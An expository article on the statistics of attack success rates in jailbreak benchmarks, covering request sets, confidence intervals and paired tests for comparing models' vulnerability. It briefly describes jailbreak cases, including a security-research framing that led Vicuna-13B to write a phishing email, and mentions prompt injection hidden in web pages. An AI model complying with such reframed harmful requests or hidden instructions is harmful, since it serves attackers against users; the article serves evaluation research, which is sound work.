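# Statistical uncertainty in differences between models' attack success rates

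## What an attack success rate estimates

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. An attack rewords such a request or adds text around it to get the model to comply. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of harmful requests for which an attack produces a response that a judge labels harmful, given a stated number of attempts. Researchers use it to say that one model is more vulnerable than another, that a safety measure worked, or that a new attack works better than an old one.

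Claims that one model is harder to attack than another usually rest on a few hundred requests, sometimes on a few dozen. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests against one model and 30 of 100 against another. The second model may be harder to break, or the gap may be due to chance and would have closed with another hundred requests or a second run on the same hundred. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how much an attack success rate (ASR) varies by chance, which depends on what we take it to measure.

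### From one request to a rate

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) publishes the full record of one case, a request for a phishing email to steal people's login details. An attack program rewrote the request as a longer prompt that opens with talk of security research. The target model (the model under attack), an open model called Vicuna-13B, wrote the email. A judge then checked the response against the original request and marked it a success. The attack used 30 queries. The attack success rate (ASR) includes this case only as a 1, where a refusal would have been a 0.

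The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model with grading instructions. It has to grade against the original request, because an attack can easily draw out a fluent answer to something harmless that nobody asked about. With yᵢ for the outcome on request i, and n requests in all, the rate is the plain average:

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Despite its name, an attack success rate (ASR) is normally the fraction of requests broken, not of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack that tries hundreds of prompts on one request and gets through once may still score a full 1 for that request, depending on the counting rule. Definitions vary, however. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the ASR for a single request as the share of attack prompts that elicit the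 harmful behavior, so a request with several prompts can contribute a fraction.

Some evaluations use a graded score instead of 0 or 1. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores a refusal as zero and any other response as the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. The mean of such scores is an ASR only if a cutoff first converts each score to 0 or 1.

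### The request sets

Three of the common request sets come from the works above. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the fourth and oldest, AdvBench, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to test their own attack.

| Set | Harmful requests | Structure | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 in the original description, 520 in later counts | Themes such as misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime, with no count per theme | Zou and colleagues |
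| HarmBench | 510 | 200 standard, 100 on copyright, 100 with a background text, 110 with an image; a second scheme sorts them into seven subjects | Mazeika and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Ten categories of ten | Chao and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Six categories, at least 50 in each | Souly and colleagues |

Recent papers still discuss the newer sets. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) covers the malware portion of JailbreakBench.

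Some benchmarks share requests. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a competition that contributed to it. StrongREJECT took 25 from AdvBench. Results on two of these sets are therefore not quite independent evidence.

Studies that name the same request set may use different numbers of requests. "HarmBench" can mean all 510 requests, the 410 that remain after its makers set 100 aside for tuning, the 400 without images, or the 300 left after dropping copyright as well. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, used those 300 for one experiment and the first 100 for two others. They put the usual size of a request set at 100 to 500 and cite evaluations that used subsets of 159, 100, 50 and 40 requests, often with little or no explanation of how they were chosen. Zou and colleagues, who created AdvBench,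 ran some tests on its first 100 requests and others on 388.

One reason test sets are small is that attacks can take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues estimate that the attack from the AdvBench paper, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request. They acknowledge that a small set can be enough when the effect is large. But with 40 requests, each outcome changes the ASR by 2.5 percentage points, and within a single JailbreakBench category, each changes it by ten points.

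### Estimate and estimand

"The attack broke A on more of these requests than B" is a descriptive statement, which anyone with the records can check by counting. "The attack would break A more often than B on requests of this kind" is an inferential statement, because it also covers requests that were not tested. Most readers of a robustness table want the inferential statement, but the table gives them only the descriptive one.

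Chouldechova and colleagues use the standard distinction between an estimand, the underlying quantity one wants to know, and an estimate, the number the evaluation produced. For an ASR, they define the estimand as the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from a stated distribution. Defining it fully requires specifying that distribution, the criterion for what counts as harmful (which the judge only approximates), and the conditions of the attack. They add that claiming model A is less safe than model B also requires the estimand to be a sensible measure of safety.

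ASR can depend heavily on the test conditions. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack with the same 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without the developer's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The ASR was 77% with the system prompt and 47% without it. "The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B" can therefore refer to many different estimands, depending on the conditions.

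What does "drawn from some distribution" mean when a handful of researchers wrote the list at their desks? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population that nobody has seen. The score on question i then splits into two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

For an ASR, xᵢ is the chance that request i breaks, averaged over all the luck of the run, and εᵢ is that luck. The variance of the average splits in the same way:

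Var(ASR) = [Var(x) + average of Var(εᵢ)] / n

Var(x) measures how much the chance of a successful attack varies between requests. It adds uncertainty because another sample would have had a different mix of easy and hard requests. The other term measures how much results vary between repeated runs of the same request.

Sometimes a developer only wants to know about a fixed list of requests, such as whether a new release still fails on the requests that an earlier release failed on. The choice of requests then adds no error, so Var(x) drops out. For example, suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success on half of 100 requests and a 10% chance on the other half. Var(x) is 0.16 and the run-to-run variance is 0.09. The ASR has a typical error of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, as an estimate for the larger population, but √(0.09/100), or 3 points, as an estimate for these 100 requests.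 If the attack, the model and the judge all gave the same result every time, the error for the fixed list would be zero, but the population estimate would still have error from the choice of requests.

Claims that one model is "more robust" than another are nearly always about the population of requests. That population is hypothetical, and it contains only requests that the benchmark's selection procedure could have produced. Mazeika and colleagues wrote their requests from a summary of four companies' usage policies. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that current models from the major developers refused when asked plainly. Beyer and colleagues warn that real-world prompts need not come from the same distribution as a benchmark's, so the true uncertainty about behavior in use is probably larger than any formula gives. The statistical model also assumes that the requests are independent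 draws, which is false when several are near-copies of one another.

### Where the randomness comes from

Four things can change when someone repeats an evaluation.

- The choice of requests. Another team with the same policies in front of it would have written a different list, perhaps an easier one.
- The attack run, meaning one execution of a randomized attack from a fresh random seed. Zou and colleagues ran the same search twice with different seeds to obtain two attack strings.
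- The sampled response. Chatbots normally choose each next word partly at random, to a degree that a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero the model should always take the likeliest word, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench both rely on this to make responses repeatable. It does not always work: Souly and colleagues got three different responses from GPT-4 to the same prompt at temperature zero.
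- The judge. Three experts who labeled 200 responses for JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time, so another panel would have flipped some labels. A language model used as a judge can vary too, or change when its provider updates it. (A judge that leans consistently one way causes bias, which is a different problem from noise.)

When an evaluation tries each request on the list once, its 0s and 1s reflect all four sources of variation. The spread of those outcomes captures the combined effect as long as chance affects each request independently. Outcomes may not be independent when requests share an attack string. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues tuned a single string on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. If that string happens to be unusually effective, it raises the chance of success across all 100 requests, and adding more requests does not average out this effect.

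### Standard error, interval and p-value

Take the 40 and 30 from the opening as invented data, and suppose that each model faced its own separate sample of 100 requests.

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if the evaluation were repeated many times. For a rate p based on n independent requests, it is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.9 percentage points for the first model and 4.6 for the second. The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 6.7 points here, compared with an observed gap of 10 points.

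A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −3 to +23 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with one twice as large as observed.

The p-value is the probability that, if the two models had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The observed gap is 1.49 standard errors (its z-score), which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, so this gap is not significant at the usual threshold. This result does not mean there is a 14% probability that the models are equal,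 and it is not evidence that they are. With 400 requests per model and the same two rates, the confidence interval would run from 3 to 17 points and the p-value would be about 0.003.

All of this concerns only noise. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this limit with a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. With enough patients, the difference would be statistically significant, but it would still not show which treatment is better, because the two estimands are different.

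In robustness testing, the same mismatch is easy to miss. HarmBench lets the target model write 512 tokens (word fragments) before judging, while JailbreakBench stops it at 150. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the text-matching judges of earlier work. A mismatch can also occur within a single table. In the AdvBench paper, the strongest version of the attack succeeded on 66.0% of 388 requests against Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% against GPT-4. Zou and colleagues drew eight responses from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any one was harmful, but ran GPT-4 at temperature zero without the eight draws. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the gap is more than five standard errors, far past any usual threshold. That calculation does not account for the difference in procedure, which the paper discloses in its text.

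## A confidence interval for one model's rate

Statisticians call the usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, the Wald interval. With k successes on n requests, an observed rate p̂ = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The half-width (the part after the ±) is largest when the rate is 50%, where it equals 0.98/√n. This maximum depends only on the number of requests, n, so a reader can calculate it before seeing any results.

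| Requests | A set of this size | Half-width at 50% | Half-width at 10% | Upper limit if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A typical small subset | 13.9 points | 8.3 points | 7.1% |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.6% |
| 200 | HarmBench, standard requests only | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.8% |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.2% |
| 400 | HarmBench without images | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.9% |
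| 520 | AdvBench | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.7% |

Halving the width takes four times as many requests. The last column uses the Clopper-Pearson interval because the Wald formula gives an interval of zero width when every attack fails.

### Four intervals and their assumptions

All the intervals here treat k as a binomial count, the number of successes in n independent attempts that each have the same chance p of success. The requests can differ in difficulty as long as they are a random sample, because each draw then has the same chance of success before the request is known. If the goal is to estimate the rate on a fixed list of requests, the intervals tend to be too wide. Requests that resemble one another break the independence assumption, as do repeated runs on the same request.

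Whichever formula is used, the interval will be too narrow if n is larger than the number of independent outcomes. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in attack results, ran 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and computed its intervals with n = 5,000. At a rate of 50%, that gives a half-width of 1.4 points. If all five runs of each prompt agreed, the data would hold only 1,000 independent outcomes and the half-width should be 3.1 points.

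The Wald interval also assumes that the observed rate is approximately normally distributed around the true rate, and that p̂(1 − p̂) approximates the unknown p(1 − p) well.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but drops the stand-in. It contains every rate p that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is the one that p itself would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

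Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval's center is slightly closer to 50% than p̂ is. A shortcut by the statisticians Agresti and Coull gives nearly the same interval by hand. It adds two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the Wald formula.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true rate, is therefore never below 95%, and it is often well above. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone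 who does not need that guarantee.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, the distribution after the test (the posterior) is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The Beta family is a standard set of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, whereas a confidence interval from a single result does not justify that statement.

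The four methods give these intervals for invented results on 100 requests:

| Successes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.03 to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.7 to 9.3% | 2.2 to 11.2% | 1.6 to 11.3% | 2.2 to 11.2% |
| 30 | 21.0 to 39.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% | 21.2 to 40.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% |
| 50 | 40.2 to 59.8% | 40.4 to 59.6% | 39.8 to 60.2% | 40.4 to 59.6% |

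At 30 or 50 successes, the choice of interval hardly matters. At five, the upper limit of the Wald interval, which is the limit that matters for judging risk, is almost two percentage points too low. With one, two or three successes, the Wald interval's lower limit falls below zero.

### When no attack succeeds

Well-defended models often score zero. If all 100 attacks on a model fail, the Wald standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 100 failures don't prove that the true rate is zero. The same thing happens when the observed rate is 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model output, uses Wilson intervals for this reason, citing the example of 180 failures in 180 trials, where the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%.

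When p̂ = 0, the Wilson upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%, for 100 requests. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing no successes. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives 3.6%.

An even simpler version, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n after no events in n trials. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. For 100 requests, the rule gives 3% rather than the two-sided interval's 3.6%, because it puts all 5% of the error on the upper side instead of 2.5% on each side. Either convention is fine if the paper names it.

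The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read about operations with no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. The 3/n figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the same paper warns that it can suggest a higher frequency for an unseen side effect than the real one.

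The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. If the scenarios were independent draws with one outcome each, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 2.8% and the rule of three gives 2.3%. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers reached 2.0% against the same model after 15 attempts. The two tests measure different things, but a rate of that size would not have been surprising after the 0% result.

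Zero successes also leave the lower limit at zero, however many trials there were. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the Clopper-Pearson method to sampled model outputs. At one temperature setting, none of the samples was harmful, so the lower bound was useless. At another, four samples were harmful, and the bounds jumped as they appeared.

The prior affects a Bayesian interval most when there are zero successes. The main alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Both are meant to express ignorance, but after 0 successes in 100 attempts the central 95% interval ends at about 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 3.6% with the uniform prior. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low in this case and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson limit. *The Role of Informative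 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues instead for a prior that uses what is known, and warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for rare enough harms, observing zero successful attacks in a limited number of trials is uninformative about a model's safety.

### How often each interval is right

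Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals by each method and counted how often these contained the true rate. They repeated this with five random seeds.

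At 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was even lower with fewer items. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage throughout, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval did well partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. They also tried other distributions. With one concentrated around a rate of 17%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples, though this problem faded fairly quickly with more data. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good coverage doesn't depend on such a match.

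An average over all rates from 0 to 1 also understates the problem for well-defended models. If the true ASR is 1% and the set has 100 requests, the chance of no successes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The Wald interval is then the single point zero, which misses the true rate. Across all possible counts, coverage is 63% for Wald, 92% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

Coverage also jumps erratically as the true rate or the number of trials changes, and no simple rule prevents this. Brown and colleagues calculated that with n = 100, the Wald interval covers a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of repetitions but a rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. This drop occurs because successes come in whole numbers. Six successes in 100 trials give a Wald interval that ends at 10.65%, so every sample with six successes covers a true rate of 10.6% but misses 10.7%. Adding trials can also reduce coverage. At a true rate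 of 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592.

Brown and colleagues found that the Wald interval can have poor coverage even when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10, the condition textbooks often give for using it. With at least ten expected successes, the worst-case coverage in large samples is 90.5% for Wald and 93.8% for Wilson.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, hoping to avoid such approximations. This method draws n outcomes from the observed ones with replacement, computes their success rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that poison the memory of AI agents, reports its success rates with these percentile bootstrap intervals. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions and still got coverage well below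 the stated level.

When outcomes are 0s and 1s, the number of successes in each resample follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the observed p̂, so the bootstrap, like the Wald formula, uses p̂ in place of the true rate. If all 100 outcomes are 0, every resample is also all 0s, and the interval again has no width. With one success in 100, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 3%, while Wilson's runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, and drawing more resamples doesn't correct the bootstrap interval.

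### When the choice stops mattering

Miller argues for the normal approximation. The central limit theorem holds for any scores with finite variance, given enough questions, so one short formula works for nearly every evaluation. Readers can compute intervals or compare models using only a table that gives the standard error in parentheses under each score. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The normal approximation is uncontroversial for two of the three evaluations in the paper's opening example, which have thousands of questions, but the third has only 164.

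Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works for thousands of items, but they object that nobody can say in advance how many are enough. The number depends on the case, and they avoid naming a cutoff. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are no worse on large samples, and SciPy, a free Python library, computes either in one line of code. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and lean towards Bayesian intervals for more complicated designs because the same approach works there too.

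The gap between the Wald and Wilson intervals depends on both the number of requests and the observed rate. The center of the Wilson interval differs from the observed rate by (½ − p̂) × z²/(n + z²), which is zero at 50% and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With 100 requests, the ends of the two intervals agree to within a percentage point for observed rates between about 30% and 70%. With 200, they do so between 10% and 90%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar comparison at a rate of 88%. With 30 cases, the Wald interval is 76.3 to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9 to 95.5%, but with 300 they differ by half a point at each end.

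Near 0 or 100%, a difference of less than a percentage point between the Wald and Wilson intervals can still be large relative to the rate. Four successes in 400 attempts give a Wald interval from 0.02% to 2.0% and a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 2.5%. Only the Wilson interval extends well above 2%, which matters to a developer who has promised to keep the rate below that level. For 0/1 outcomes, there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval at every rate.

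The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta formulas apply only to counts of successes, so they can't be used for graded scores such as StrongREJECT's ratings or HarmBench's fractional scores. Miller's general formula can, and it gives the standard error as the standard deviation of the n scores divided by √n. Using √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for graded scores tends to make the intervals too wide. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had used it this way.

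## Testing the difference between two models

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 200 requests against model A and on 28 of the same 200 against model B (invented data). The ASRs are 20% and 14%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Whether chance could easily produce this gap depends on both rates and on the number of requests on which the attack succeeds against both models.

### Treating the models as separate samples

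The simplest test uses the standard error for two separate samples, ignoring that both models faced the same requests. The standard errors are 2.8 points for A and 2.5 for B, so the difference has a standard error of 3.7 points. The gap is 1.60 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 and a 95% interval from −1.3 to 13.3 points.

The textbook two-proportion z-test differs only in using a pooled rate for both standard errors, because its null hypothesis is that both models have the same true rate. Pooling the data here gives 68 successes in 400 attempts, or 17%, and changes z only in the third decimal place.

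Some papers use the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the outcomes and compares the models' ranks. When every outcome is a 0 or a 1, the ranks hold no more information than the counts, and the test is almost identical to the two-proportion z-test. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) used it to compare seven models, with 250 outcomes each, and found 14 of the 21 pairs significantly different, without correcting for the number of tests.

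The z-test relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few successes. Fisher's exact test avoids this by fixing the total number of successes and calculating the probability of each way they could be split between the models by chance. For example, an attack might succeed on 5 of 100 requests against one model and 0 of 100 against another. If the models were equally vulnerable, the five successes would be a random five of the 200 outcomes, and the probability that all five fall on the first model would be 3.0%. Adding the equal probability that all five fall on the second model gives a p-value of 0.06. The z-test gives 0.02 for the same data. For 40 successes against 28, Fisher's p-value is about 0.14.

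Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues used it to construct intervals for the odds ratio, which is the odds of success on one model divided by the odds on the other. They found that the intervals were too wide, especially in small samples. With ten items per model, 17% of the intervals were infinitely wide, and with 100 items, 1.9% were. They cite a proof that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which assume that one model always succeeds and the other always fails.

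### Overlapping intervals

Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a significant difference, though many readers skip the test and look only at the error bars. In the example, the 95% Wilson intervals overlap, running from 15.0 to 26.1% for A and from 9.9 to 19.5% for B, but the difference could still be significant.

Suppose both rates have the same standard error, s. Their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the gap becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. For example, if the attack had broken A on 45 requests instead of 40, A's interval would run from 17.3% to 28.8% and still overlap B's, but the unpaired p-value would be 0.03.

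Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, include this error in a list of 25 common misinterpretations. Their example has intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the difference has a p-value of 0.03. They give two rules that do work for independent estimates:

- If two 95% intervals don't overlap, p is below 0.05.
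- If one interval contains the other estimate, p is above 0.05.

The running example falls between these rules because the intervals overlap but neither contains the other model's rate. When both models are tested on the same requests, only the rule about non-overlapping intervals still holds. The other can fail because pairing often reduces the standard error of the difference.

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is much stricter than a 5% test. *Contrasting Diversity Values* simulated 10,000 pairs of samples from populations with the same mean, and the 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of pairs, whereas a 5% test would find no difference in 95%. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to matching the test. Mistaking overlap for a formal test is still common enough that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* warns authors and reviewers about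 it, and *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* tells readers not to compare its models this way.

### Using the shared requests

A paired comparison uses both models' outcomes on each request. The two sets of invented results below both have 40 successful attacks on model A and 28 on model B, but the models fail mostly on the same requests in one set and mostly on different requests in the other.

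| | High agreement: B breaks | High agreement: B holds | Low agreement: B breaks | Low agreement: B holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breaks | 22 | 18 | 10 | 30 |
| A holds | 6 | 154 | 18 | 142 |

Discordant requests break one model but not the other. There are 24 of them with high agreement (18 break only A and 6 break only B) and 48 with low agreement (30 and 18). In both cases, 12 more requests break A than B.

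Miller recommends subtracting B's score from A's on each request and treating the differences as a single sample. With 0/1 outcomes, each difference is 1, −1 or 0. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. If b requests break only A and c break only B, this is very nearly

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error for the paired test is 2.4 points with high agreement and 3.4 points with low agreement, compared with 3.7 points for the unpaired test. The gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors with high agreement and 1.7 with low agreement.

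McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant requests. With high agreement, 176 requests gave the same outcome on both models, so they don't favor either one. If the models are equally vulnerable, each of the other 24 is as likely to break only A as only B, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer heads in 24 tosses is 1.13%, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.023. With low agreement, the same calculation uses the probability of 18 or fewer heads in 48 tosses, and the p-value is 0.11.

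| Test | High agreement (18 against 6) | Low agreement (30 against 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| z-test with the paired standard error | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| McNemar, normal approximation | 0.014 | 0.08 |

If a paper reports only 20% and 14%, readers therefore can't tell whether the difference is significant, although the totals limit the range of possible paired p-values. All these tests assume that requests are independent. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error for when they aren't.

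### Which version of McNemar's test

When two models are equal, the exact test produces a false alarm at most 5% of the time. In practice the rate is much lower, which makes real differences harder to detect. The mid-p version reduces this problem by subtracting the probability of the observed split from the p-value. With high agreement, a 6–18 split has a probability of 0.008, so the p-value drops from 0.023 to 0.015. The normal approximation divides b − c by √(b + c) to get a z-score.

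Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, though it isn't guaranteed to stay below 5% in other scenarios. The normal approximation averaged 4.3% and peaked at 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation, and against using the normal approximation with a continuity correction, a small adjustment that makes it about as cautious as the exact test.

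They point out that their averages give a lot of weight to rates near 0% and 100%, which typical medical studies rarely produce. Tests of well-defended models often produce such rates, so the exact test's conservatism matters more in those tests.

The choice between the exact p-value and the mid-p value can decide whether a result counts as significant. In one example, from a study of 161 cancer patients, 16 responded to treatment only after an additional course of therapy and 6 only before it. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. A researcher should choose the version before seeing the data, since picking the smaller value afterwards raises the false alarm rate.

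The exact test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant requests. If five requests are discordant and all five break only A, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six, the p-value is below 0.05 only if all six are in the same direction. If no request is discordant, the exact p-value is 1, and the normal approximation is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

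The exact version remains common. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, used it to compare two variants of the same prompts, with 100 prompts per comparison. In one comparison, the ASR against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52% to 28%, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶. This implies that 26 prompts succeeded only in the first variant and 2 only in the second. An unpaired z-test on the same totals gives a p-value of about 0.0004. Both p-values are far below any usual threshold, so the choice of test did not affect whether the result was significant. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

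### When pairing helps

Pairing removes noise from the choice of requests to the extent that the same requests tend to break both models. Miller shows that it lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where n is the number of requests and x_A and x_B are a request's probabilities of breaking models A and B. Random variation between responses to the same request doesn't affect this term, because it is independent across the two models.

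If the two sets of outcomes have equal variance, a correlation of r between them cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction r. (Miller's worked example gives a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.) In the running example, pairing cuts the variance by 58% when agreement is high (r = 0.59) and by 16% when it is low (r = 0.16). Pairing with high agreement reduces the variance as much as running the unpaired test on 2.4 times as many requests.

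In capability tests, two models' results are usually positively correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to get the same questions right, and that a paired test can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired test can. Two models trained to refuse different things could agree much less. If their results were negatively correlated, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, and the unpaired test would understate the uncertainty.

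Randomness in the responses also limits agreement. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 9 out of 18 on its first run of one condition and 8 out of 18 on a retest, but its verdicts differed between the two runs on 7 of the 18 items.

When a paper gives only totals, or when two papers tested different subsets of a benchmark, the results can't be paired and the unpaired test is the fallback. This test tends to overstate the p-value if the models' outcomes are positively correlated. In that case, a clearly significant unpaired result would normally remain significant in a paired test, while a non-significant one might become significant.

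Pairing is more doubtful when an attack searches for a separate prompt for each model. Both models still face the same request, so McNemar's test can compare how often the whole procedure succeeds. But each search adds randomness, which weakens the correlation between the models' outcomes, and a model can look robust because the search got stuck. When all requests share one attack string, their outcomes are dependent, and neither the paired nor the unpaired test accounts for this.

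Testing B with prompts optimized against A causes a different problem. The outcomes can be paired by prompt, but the attack could adapt only to A. A very small p-value would then show that the prompts work better on the model they were built for, which is weak evidence that A is easier to attack.

### An interval for the gap

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the precision of its measurement. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, although the trials agree perfectly on the difference. An interval shows the estimate and its precision separately.

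With high agreement, the paired standard error gives a 95% interval from 1.3 to 10.7 points. The difference is significant, but it could be too small to matter or nearly twice as large as observed. With low agreement, the interval is −0.8 to 12.8 points and the p-value is 0.11. A test with thousands of requests could give the same p-value but an interval that rules out any gap above 2 points. Checking only whether an interval includes zero amounts to a significance test and ignores how large the difference could be.

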